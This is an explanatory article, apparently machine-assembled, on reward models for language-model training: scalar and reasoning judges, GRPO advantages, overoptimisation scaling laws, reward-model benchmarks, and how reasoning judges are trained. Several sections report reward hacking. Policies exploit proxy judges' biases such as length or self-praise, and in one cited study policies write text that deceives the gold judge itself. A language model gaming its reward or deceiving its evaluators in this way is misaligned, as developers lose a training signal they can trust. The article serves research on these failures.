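# Generative and Reasoning Reward Models: Benchmark Scores and Results in Training

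## What reward models do and how they are tested

A reward model scores a language model's responses so that training can make good responses more likely and bad ones less likely. Developers need one wherever no program can check the answer, as with advice, essays or ordinary conversation. Reward models were developed alongside reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method's three basic steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect people's preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. The usual reward model outputs a single number. Since 2024, researchers have also built reward models that are full language models and write out a judgment, often after reasoning. These do well on the benchmarks used to compare reward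 models.

A reward model benchmark is typically a fixed set of response pairs, with the better response in each pair labelled. Two reward models that both pick the labelled response in 90 pairs out of 100 may or may not train equally good language models, depending on how training uses their scores. Developers have a practical reason to hope they will, since scoring a fixed set of pairs takes much less compute than a full training run.

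### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the policy. In each training step, the policy samples several responses, called rollouts, to each prompt in a batch. The reward model scores each rollout, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring rollouts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The next step samples new rollouts from the updated policy.

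Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran this loop with eight rollouts per prompt and a language model that graded each rollout from 0 to 9. They trained for up to 1,200 steps, which took about five days. The reward was the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the grader gave each. If the grader put half its probability on 6 and half on 7, the reward was 6.5. This weighting separates rollouts that would otherwise tie.

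### What a reward model puts out

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) includes an example that shows how the main designs differ. A user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." Response A is better because the user asked for two.

A scalar reward model reads the prompt with one response and returns one number, with no text. Its builders take a language model and add a small linear layer that turns the final hidden state into a score. Suppose it gives A 1.2 and B 0.4. The numbers mean nothing singly, since adding a constant to both would change no prediction. Their difference matters, through the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

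P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r is the score. If A scores 0.8 higher than B, the probability that a person would prefer A is 0.69. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the human choice. The loss on this pair is 0.37 if the annotator chose A and 1.17 if the annotator chose B. In the second case, the update moves the two scores closer together.

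A generative reward model, or judge, gives its verdict as text. A direct judge reads the prompt and both responses and immediately answers "A" or "B"; the probability of each token also shows how firm the verdict is. A reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first. In the ocean example, the reasoning judge that Mahan and colleagues trained wrote that A lacked detail, but that the question asked for two species and B named three, so it chose A. Written reasoning does not guarantee a correct verdict, though. The same underlying model without that training wrote a longer analysis covering helpfulness, accuracy and depth, credited B with the fuller list, and chose B.

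### From scores to updates

Much current work, including that of Liu and colleagues, uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO takes each rollout's reward, subtracts the mean reward of the group of rollouts for the same prompt, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines whether training makes every token in that rollout more or less likely, and how strongly.

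Take eight rollouts and a judge that either accepts (reward 1) or rejects (reward 0). If it accepts only one, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331, so the accepted rollout has an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = 2.65 and each rejected one −0.38. If it accepts six, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each accepted rollout then has an advantage of only 0.25/0.433 = 0.58, and each of the two rejected ones −1.73. If all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. (These figures divide by the group size when computing the standard deviation, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by seven instead gives 2.47 and 0.54.)

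A judge's error cancels out if it raises all eight rewards by the same amount, because the mean rises with them, but not if it favours one rollout over the others. Errors of the second kind do the most damage on hard prompts. If all eight responses are wrong and the judge accepts one, that response receives an advantage of 2.65. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all rollouts succeed or nearly all fail, and that some researchers drop the division for this reason. Without it, the accepted responses in the two cases above would have advantages of 0.875 and 0.25.

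GRPO is based on proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict the remaining reward at each token, and the advantage is the actual return minus that prediction. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) also introduced a clipping rule, which GRPO also uses. Under this rule, once an update has changed a token's probability by more than a set ratio, the objective offers no further gain from changing it in the same direction.

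In online direct preference optimization (online DPO), the policy samples two responses and a judge only has to pick the better one. The loss then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a fixed reference model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a version by Guo and colleagues in which a language model is the judge at every training iteration.

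Best-of-N sampling uses a reward model without training the policy. The policy generates N responses, and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the answer. A larger N selects more strongly for high scores, so researchers also use best-of-N to test reward models under strong optimization with little compute.

### Accuracy on fixed pairs and quality after training

Researchers test reward models in two ways. One is to measure benchmark accuracy, the share of fixed pairs in which the model picks the response labelled better. The other is to optimise a policy against the reward model and have a separate evaluator assess the resulting policy's responses.

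A benchmark tests every reward model on the same responses, chosen beforehand. In training, the responses depend on the reward model, because each update moves the policy towards whatever scored well in the previous step. Suppose two judges each err on ten pairs in a hundred, one with no pattern and the other always by overrating responses that praise their own quality. If a policy trained with the second judge happens to produce self-praise, it will be rewarded and will produce more at every step. Before long, most rollouts may be of a kind that made up a tenth of the benchmark or did not appear in it at all.

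*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the same problem in terms of the reward model's training data, which is finite, while the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length. As the policy changes, it produces responses less and less like those in the data, and the reward model has to extrapolate. Reward hacking, or overoptimisation, occurs when the reward keeps rising while quality stays flat or falls.

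### The overoptimisation curve

Researchers had often seen this happen before anyone measured it carefully, because a proper measurement would need a very large number of expensive human labels throughout the optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human labellers with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores were treated as the truth. Such a model is now usually called a gold judge. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response it scored higher as the better one. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by PPO or best-of-N, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold judge.

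The proxy score rose, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score followed

- best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

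where α stands for the early gain and β for the damage that accumulates with distance. The first formula is a parabola. Gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. In the second, the peak comes where log d = α/β − 1. Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, so their policies could go further before the decline set in. The best-of-N formula also passed a demanding check: the researchers chose it from data with N up to 1,000 and then tested it at N = 60,000.

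Gao and colleagues attribute the gold score's fall, rather than a mere leveling off, mainly to the policy's shift away from the proxy's training data. If the proxy score were just the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high proxy scores would select for both quality and noise, in proportion to their variances. With noise variance at a third of the gold variance, three quarters of any proxy gain would be a gain in the gold score, so progress would slow but not reverse. They give length as an example of the effect of the shift. If longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. In other experiments, they had seen policies write far too much for this reason.

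Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, they found that achievable gold reward grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Because of the logarithm, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit on gold reward by only about a tenth. Their proof covers any way of fitting a reward model to the comparisons, but it assumes that the comparisons are the only source of information about quality. A judge built on a capable language model arguably supplies other information, so the limit may not apply to it in the same way.

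In 2022, Gao and colleagues conjectured that proxy reward models with equal loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimisation equally well, whatever mix of model size and data had produced that loss. They found weak evidence for this, but all their proxies were scalar models with the same architecture as the gold judge. Their design also could not measure any difference between the gold judge's preferences and people's, and every later gold-judge experiment has the same limit.

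### Judges that write

Generative reward models appeared two years later. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a solution to a mathematical or algorithmic problem was correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. In one version, the reasoning judge, the model first wrote out a step-by-step check, and the score was the average over 32 such checks. In one test problem, a man replaces a $60 cable package with a $10 streaming service and two others that cost $10 each, with 20% off the pair. He saves $34, but the solution being checked counted the pair as $10 before the discount and got $42. A scalar model scored this solution 0.999, while the reasoning judge found the faulty step and scored it 0.0015. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, best-of-N selection with the reasoning judge raised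 the share of problems solved from 73% to 93.4%.

Mahan and colleagues applied the approach to general preferences and found that high accuracy on familiar pairs may not carry over to different ones. They trained several kinds of reward model from the same 8-billion-parameter language model on pairs about mathematics, code and logic. On held-out pairs from the same source, the scalar and direct models reached about 94% and the best reasoning judge 90.2%. On the reasoning portion of RewardBench, a benchmark with different prompts and responses, the order reversed. The reasoning judge scored 87.2% and the direct judge 70.8%, while the scalar Bradley–Terry model scored below the 50% expected by chance.

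This is encouraging for reasoning judges, since a policy in training also produces unfamiliar responses. But RewardBench is also a fixed set, and nobody had optimised its responses to score highly with the judge under test. Best-of-N, as Zhang and colleagues used it, applies some optimisation pressure, but it only chooses among an unchanged model's responses. Mahan and colleagues left reward hacking against generative reward models to future work.

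In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested judges including two that agreed almost equally well with their gold judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. On a chance-corrected measure of agreement with a maximum of 100, a direct judge with written grading criteria scored 89.72 and a smaller reasoning judge scored 89.34. Policies trained against the direct judge ended up reward hacking, earning high scores from that judge but poor ones from the gold judge. Policies trained against the reasoning judge earned high scores from both, but the researchers found that they did so with text that deceived the gold judge as well.

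## Reading a benchmark score

Anyone choosing a reward model starts with published scores, mostly from RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, PPE and JudgeBench. These benchmarks differ in what counts as a correct choice and in the score expected from random guessing, so the same score on two of them does not indicate the same performance.

### What the benchmarks test

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six domains, each prompt comes with four responses, only one of them right, and a model earns a point for picking it. Random guessing therefore scores 25%, compared with 50% on a benchmark made of pairs. The five domains are factuality, math, safety (chiefly when to refuse), precise instruction following (such as "Answer without the letter u") and focus, meaning whether the response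 addresses the question at all.

The sixth domain, ties, has prompts with many right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it gets further credit if the gap between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores. Since there are 160 instruction-following prompts and 495 focus prompts, each instruction-following prompt counts about three times as much as each focus prompt.

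The original RewardBench used pairs of responses, and its leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2. The Stanford AIMS Lab classifies the original as saturated (*RewardBench* entry), but not RewardBench 2, on which 188 models have been tested (*RewardBench 2* entry).

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a reward model can tell substance from style. GPT-4o wrote both responses in most pairs, so that a reward model could not simply favour the stronger writer. In one example, the right and wrong versions of a sentence about Schrödinger's cat differ only in that the wrong one has "entanglement" instead of "superposition". An 8-billion-parameter reward model gave the right version 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47. It gave 4.66 to a longer wrong version with a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

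Each response in RM-Bench exists in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Pairing each style of the right response with each style of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "hard" comparisons, the wrong response has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward, among the strongest reward models of 2024, got 46.6% of the hard comparisons right, below the 50% expected from guessing.

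*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which has two parts. The first is 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two anonymous models. The second takes prompts from five tests with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following, and includes 32 responses from one model to each prompt. These groups of responses resemble the rollouts that a reward model scores in training. The researchers dropped prompts that the model almost always got right or wrong. The best evaluator on the votes, an ensemble of judges, agreed with people only 68.6% of the time, presumably in part because people disagree with each other.

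Each pair of responses in *JudgeBench* contains one that is objectively correct and one that is not. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) sampled GPT-4o repeatedly on hard problems and kept the problems it sometimes solved and sometimes failed. They then paired a correct attempt with an incorrect one for each problem, which gave 350 pairs. They reasoned that a model that cannot answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its good answers from its bad ones. GPT-4o did only slightly better than guessing as a judge. Reward models scored 59–64%, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025).

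### How researchers run judges on them

A scalar model's choice is the response it scores highest. To test a judge, the experimenter also has to pick a prompt and a format, and both affect the result.

Malik and colleagues tested judges in two formats. In the first, the judge compared all four responses and picked the best. In the second, it rated each response separately from 1 to 10, and earned half a point if the right response tied for the top rating with one other, or a third of a point if it tied with two others. They reported each judge's higher score from the two formats. They noticed that judges tended to give several of the four responses the same rating. Such ties also matter in training, because rollouts with equal rewards provide no learning signal for GRPO.

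Other papers run the same benchmark differently. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the ties domain, reserves 500 prompts for development and averages three runs. Leaving out ties alone would lower the score of LMUnit, a leading judge, from 82.1 to 80.5, according to the figures Malik and colleagues published. Scores from different papers can therefore differ by a point or two for reasons unrelated to the models.

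The wording of the judge's instructions can matter much more. Frick and colleagues found that, on PPE's checkable questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the right response in 68% of pairs when given the Arena-Hard benchmark's instructions and in 59% when given AlpacaEval's. The Arena-Hard instructions have the judge write its own answer before analysing both responses.

On JudgeBench, Tan and colleagues show each pair twice, in both orders, and count contradictory verdicts as wrong. This rule rightly penalises position bias, but it gives judges and scalar models different chance scores. A judge that guesses at random each time would score 25%, because it has to be right in both orders. Order makes no difference to a scalar model, so one that guesses would score 50%.

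### Current leaders

On RewardBench 2 in 2025, a scalar model scored higher than every generative reward model. Skywork-Reward-V2, with 8 billion parameters, led with 84.1. The best judge was LMUnit, built on a 72-billion-parameter model, at 82.1, and the best general-purpose model was Gemini 2.5 Pro at 79.5. These scores are averages, and the differences within domains can be much larger. Gemini was 12 points ahead of the Skywork model on math (89.8 against 77.6) and 18 behind on focus (80.5 against 98.4).

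In June 2026, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-RM*, compared several earlier reward models on three of the benchmarks:

| Reward model | Type | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | scalar | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Auto-Rubric, Qwen3 32B | judge with written criteria | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |
| RRM, 32B | reasoning judge | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |

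The small scalar model scores higher than both judges on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, Auto-Rubric beats it by 0.9 points, and RationaleRM, a judge whose written reasons are also scored during training, beats it by two points with a score of 82.0. On 350 pairs, 0.9 points is three pairs, and the sampling error of a score near 80 is about two points, so JudgeBench hardly separates these models. Chen and colleagues' system, a judge that looks up criteria and runs checking tools as needed, outperformed the conventional judges they compared it with.

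Judges led on PPE's human votes in 2024, when GPT-4o agreed with 67.7% of them and the best scalar model, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6%. On the checkable questions, Athene-RM-70B came first with 69%, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 68%. A claim that one type of reward model leads should therefore include the benchmark and the date. General-purpose models have also improved since Malik and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a newer one might well change the ranking.

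### What happened when researchers used the models

Malik and colleagues also tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict results in use. For best-of-N, they had 113 reward models each choose among 16 responses per prompt from Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI at an early stage of its post-training. The prompts came from seven standard tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. Benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the average result after selection. Of the scores in the benchmark's six domains, those for factuality predicted this average best, and those for math were especially informative about results in mathematics and coding. The researchers deliberately chose a fairly weak generator because stronger ones got so many of the 16 responses right that the choice of reward model made little difference. The correlation may therefore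 be lower when the responses come from a strong model.

In the second test, they trained the same Tülu model by PPO, once with each of 17 reward models, and averaged each trained model's scores over nine tasks. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1.

| Reward models | Runs | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tülu, trained on Tülu preference data, some with Skywork data added | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
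| Built on Tülu, deliberately trained on flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tülu, trained on Skywork data only | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The last two columns use different sets of tasks, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.)

In the first row, reward models that differed by nearly 19 points on the benchmark produced policies with no visible difference in quality. The best policy, at 60.7, came from a reward model that scored 55.5, while the highest-scoring reward model in the group produced a policy that scored 59.8. The benchmark score was still useful for identifying bad reward models. One that scored 22.1 left the policy where it began, and one that scored 6.1 ruined it.

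The last row is more surprising because the three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores of all 17 and the best results in best-of-N, yet the policies they trained barely improved. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, meaning that the reward model and the policy descended from differently post-trained models. Those models, Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, were still closely related, since both start from the Llama 3.1 8B base model. The gap remained when the researchers changed the strength of the penalty that holds the policy near its starting point. A developer relying on RM-Bench, PPE or the original RewardBench would have been misled in the same way, because the Llama-based models scored well on all three.

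Three runs with one policy are weak evidence for a general rule, and the experiment does not establish why lineage matters. It also covers only scalar models, all Bradley–Terry models that the researchers trained themselves, so it does not show whether the same drop affects prompted judges. A prompted judge usually comes from a different lineage than the policy. If the drop did affect judges, using a commercial model to train an open one would be a poor idea. Later experiments that train policies against reasoning and direct judges provide more direct evidence.

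Frick and colleagues tested nine scalar reward models by having people judge policies trained with them. They used each reward model to label responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, trained a copy of that model on each set of labels with DPO, and collected 12,190 votes on the copies through Chatbot Arena. Five copies ended above the original model's rating of 1178. The other four, including the one trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters), ended slightly below it, within the margin of error. Accuracy on PPE's human votes predicted the ranking best, with a correlation of 77%, while among these strong reward models a higher score on the original RewardBench tended to go with a worse policy. A reward model's score in its weakest category also predicted more than its average did. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any domain in which the reward model is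 weak. All these correlations are rough because they are based on only nine reward models. The training data was also fixed in advance, which gave the policies less opportunity to exploit errors than PPO would have.

### Equally accurate models, different policies

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) studied the same relationship with more comparisons and no human votes. They trained ten reward models from one Llama model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each, and optimised a policy against each reward model. Each reward model in turn served as the gold judge for the other nine, giving 90 combinations. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's quality was 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO.

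Reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. Under strong best-of-N selection, the gold score hardly fell with one gold judge but fell for nearly every proxy with another, although the accuracies were in the same range. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy predicted policy performance somewhat better when they tested on five responses per prompt instead of two, which favours designs like that of RewardBench 2.

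*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, while training also depends on how far apart it scores them. The paper measures this spread as reward variance, the variance of the scores over the responses that the current policy is likely to produce.

Suppose a policy writes four responses, A to D, in descending order of quality, and a benchmark adds a fifth, E, which is gibberish that this policy would never write. Two reward models score them as follows:

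| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.30 | −1.00 |
| Second model | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.49 | −1.00 |

Both models rank all ten pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 100%. In training, only A to D occur. Subtracting the mean reward gives advantages of 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6 for the first model, and 0.015, 0.005, −0.005 and −0.015 for the second. The second model's advantages push the policy in the same direction but are a fortieth as large. Its reward variance is 0.000125, compared with 0.2 for the first, which is 1,600 times smaller. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance, so the minimum time is about twelve times longer with the second model.

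They tested this on a policy of 2.8 billion parameters, with a strong reward model as the gold judge. One of the reward models used in training was the gold judge with its scores squeezed into a narrower range, which kept its ranking perfect. Others were ordinary proxies that ranked the policy's own responses correctly only 59–66% of the time. Over six passes through the data, the squeezed model raised the gold score significantly more slowly than less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes, one proxy also beat training on the gold judge itself. This advantage does not last, because with longer training against a proxy the gold score levels off sooner and may decline through reward hacking. Reward variance after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold score, and an average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94. Both figures come from only a handful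 of reward models.

The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model may give one policy's typical responses widely different scores and another's similar scores. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from policy to policy. One of the four had the highest variance for every policy but scored only 65.4 on RewardBench. It produced the largest rise in its own reward, but this did not carry over to the gold score. A reward model therefore needs enough variance to train the policy quickly and enough accuracy to train it in the right direction.

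These main experiments used RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, so in the example above both models would produce the same advantages, 1.34 for A and −1.34 for D. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold with GRPO. However, the division enlarges noise along with signal. If the second model's scores varied by 0.02 from one reading to the next, the order of A to D under GRPO would be largely due to chance.

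### Uses of a score

A benchmark score is a reasonable basis for choosing a reward model for best-of-N. Razin and colleagues show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use, because only the top-ranked response matters, not the distances between scores. Domain scores also help, so someone selecting solutions to math problems should look at the math score before the average. In VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production*, Lambert, a co-author of RewardBench 2, also recommends the benchmark for choosing a model to filter training data.

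The score can rule out weak reward models for reinforcement learning. In the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues, reward models scoring below about 42 gave clearly worse policies, but from about 50 upwards, a higher score no longer predicted a better policy. They advise developers to take a model from their own policy's lineage and train it with the data and settings of a high-scoring reward model, instead of downloading the top model on the leaderboard. To rank the remaining candidates, a developer can sample several responses per prompt from the policy to be trained, label the correct ones, and measure how often each candidate ranks the responses correctly and how far apart it scores them.

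## Training a reward model to reason before it judges

Language models learn to reason on problems with known answers. The model writes out its working, a program compares the final answer with the known one, and training reinforces the attempts that reached the right answer. Labelled preferences make it possible to train a judge of essays the same way, even though no program can work out how good an essay is. If an annotator preferred response A, then "A" counts as the correct verdict for that pair, and a program can check whether the judge reached it. If the annotator was careless, a judge that rightly disagrees is marked wrong.

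To train a reasoning judge, developers collect labelled preferences, optionally fine-tune the judge on reasoning written by a stronger model, and then use reinforcement learning to reward it for correct verdicts. Four systems from the spring of 2025 established this method. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own judging principles. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that drafts criteria or solves the problem itself before giving a verdict. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) describes RRM, which learned to judge without example judgments to imitate. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge trained only on synthetic preferences.

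| System | Starting model | Example judgments to imitate | Data for reinforcement learning | Reward, right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-GRM | Gemma 2, 27B | 186,000 | 237,000 | 1 / −1 |
| RM-R1 | Qwen2.5 Instruct, 7B to 32B | 8,700 | 64,000 | 1 / −1 |
| RRM | Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 7B to 32B | none | 420,000 | 1 / −1 |
| J1 | Llama Instruct, 8B and 70B | none | 22,000 | 1 / 0 |

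(RM-R1 also has versions that start from the distilled Qwen models and skip the example judgments, since those models already reason at length.)

### Labelled preferences

J1 needs no human labels. For each of 17,000 real user requests, a language model wrote an altered version and answered it, and that answer served as the worse response to the original request. For another 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response was an attempt with the wrong final answer. RRM's data include 80,000 pairs that GPT-4o labelled and about 180,000 in which a rule-based checker found one answer correct and the other incorrect.

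Preference data can contain accidental clues to the right verdict. Chen, Li and colleagues found one in the Skywork preference set, which several of these projects used. In about 30% of the set, the worse response consistently contained a marker that opens a chat turn, and the better response did not. A judge could have earned full reward on these pairs just by looking for the marker, so the researchers removed the pairs.

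Leaving out training data on one subject can also lower accuracy on another. When Liu, Wang and colleagues left out the preference data on mathematics, DeepSeek-GRM's accuracy on Chat Hard, the part of the original RewardBench with difficult chat comparisons, fell from 78.3 to 70.4. They also dropped pairs that a small model judged correctly in all three attempts. A model learns little from such pairs under GRPO, because all the judgments in a group tend to earn the same reward.

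### Learning from a stronger model's judgments

Distillation means fine-tuning a model on text that a stronger model wrote. To make examples for RM-R1, Chen, Li and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge just under 9,000 pairs and explain its verdicts. About a quarter of the verdicts were wrong, mostly on the harder chat pairs. For each wrong verdict, they gave OpenAI's o3 the faulty judgment and the correct verdict, and had it write a new explanation that led to the correct one.

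DeepSeek-GRM's training examples came from DeepSeek-V2.5, which judged each set of responses three times. The researchers threw out wrong judgments and dropped any set where all three judgments were right. Some sets were too hard for the model, so the researchers ran another round with the correct answer in the prompt. Judgments from this round sometimes skipped the criticism, especially on reasoning tasks. A model can reach a verdict with less reasoning when the prompt contains it, and o3's explanations for RM-R1 may have the same fault.

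This stage adds a modest benchmark gain when reinforcement learning follows. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 68.7 across four benchmark scores without the example judgments and 69.9 with them. Distillation raised the score of RM-R1's 32B version on the original RewardBench from 90.8 to 91.4. It also made RM-R1's training steadier. In a 14B model that started without distillation, the judgments grew longer as the model learned to reason, but the reward dropped sharply near the end of training.

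Liu, Yu and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, relied much more heavily on distillation. Their reasoning judges, built on Qwen3 models, learned from about 164,000 examples to reproduce both the gold judge's reasoning and its score. Reinforcement learning came second and mainly fixed the format. After distillation alone, 5–10% of the judgments were unusable, for instance because the text repeated endlessly. Reinforcement learning brought this below 1%. Policies trained with reasoning judges scored well with the gold judge only if those judges had learned from its reasoning.

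### Two reward functions

During reinforcement learning, the judge is the policy being trained. It writes several judgments of the same pair of responses, a program scores each one, and GRPO reinforces those that scored above the group's average.

J1's main reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if it does not, while RM-R1 uses 1 and −1. If three of five judgments of a pair are right, J1's rewards have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.49, and RM-R1's have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.98. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages in both cases, 0.82 for each right judgment and −1.22 for each wrong one.

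Whitehouse and colleagues trained the 8B version of J1 with an added penalty for wrong verdicts. Its score on JudgeBench rose from 42.0 to 44.9, but its score on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs about obeying detailed constraints, fell from 48.3 to 42.0. GRPO treats the reward schemes with and without the penalty alike as long as every judgment contains a readable verdict, so these shifts are probably mostly chance variation between training runs. Differences of a few points on small benchmarks elsewhere in this literature could also be due to chance.

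The second kind of reward suits a judge that grades one response at a time. Liu, Yu and colleagues had the gold judge grade each response from 0 to 9, and rewarded the smaller judge for coming close:

reward = (81 − error²) / 81

The error is the difference between the two grades, and 81 is the square of the largest possible error. The reward is 1 for an exact match, 0.95 for an error of 2, 0.56 for an error of 6 and 0 for an error of 9. A judgment without a valid grade gets −1.

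The penalty for an invalid grade can obscure the differences between valid ones. For example, suppose that of eight judgments of one response, three match the gold grade, two are off by 1, two are off by 2, and one is invalid. The invalid judgment has an advantage of −2.64, while the exact matches have 0.40 and the judgments off by 2 have 0.33, so the training signal hardly distinguishes exact matches from judgments off by 2. If the invalid judgment had been a fourth exact match, the exact matches would have an advantage of 0.76 and the judgments off by 2 would have −1.68. If 5–10% of judgments are invalid at random, between a third and a little over half of groups of eight contain at least one. This may partly explain why reinforcement learning improved the format so much more than the grading.

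The squared-error reward requires a gold grade for every response, and people find it easier to say which of two responses is better. DeepSeek-GRM and a second version of J1 therefore produce grades but learn mostly from comparisons. DeepSeek-GRM reads all the responses together and gives each a score from 1 to 10. When there are two or more responses, training rewards it if the one labelled best gets the highest score, with no tie. Scores of 9 and 8 receive the same reward as scores of 6 and 1, so this reward doesn't fix what a 6 means. The second version of J1 scores one response at a time, and training rewards it when its scores for the two responses are in the right order. To reduce position bias, Whitehouse and colleagues also tried rewarding the main version of J1 only when it chose correctly in both orders of presentation.

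### What the judge writes before its verdict

The reward does not specify how the judge should reason, so developers use the prompt to steer the judge's reasoning. RM-R1 prompts the judge to classify the task first. For mathematics, code and other multi-step reasoning problems, the judge solves the problem and checks both responses against its solution. For chat, which here includes safety questions, it writes criteria suited to the question, gives each a percentage weight, justifies the weights, and compares the responses on each criterion, quoting from both. With reinforcement learning alone, the 32B model scored 89.5 on RewardBench. Adding criteria to the prompt raised the score to 90.1, and adding the classification step raised it to 90.8.

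DeepSeek-GRM's principles serve the same purpose as RM-R1's criteria. Liu, Wang and colleagues first tested whether principles help. GPT-4o scored 76.1 on Chat Hard without principles and 75.9 with principles it had written itself. It scored 77.8 with only those of its own principles that had led to correct verdicts. Good principles therefore help a little, but a model doesn't reliably write them without training. With principles from the trained DeepSeek-GRM, GPT-4o scored 78.1. Training DeepSeek-GRM without principles lowered its four-score average from 69.9 to 67.5.

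The other two systems have simpler prompts. RRM's lists general criteria such as accuracy and harmlessness, and J1's instructs the model to give criteria, a comparison and, where useful, a reference answer. J1 did about as well with a prompt that required a plan first. The length of J1's judgments settled at around 500 tokens. RRM's training increased the share of judgments with signs of self-checking, such as the word "wait", from 53% to 63%.

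The 2025 survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes explicit criteria as a recent trend in generative reward models and warns that a policy may exploit gaps in the criteria.

### Gains on benchmarks

All four systems improved on their starting models or on comparable judges. J1's 70B version rose from 85.4 to 93.3 on RewardBench and from 69.5 to 82.7 on RM-Bench. On JudgeBench, where a judge has to be right in both orders of the responses, it rose from 48.6 to 60.0. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 68.9 on JudgeBench without any training as a judge.

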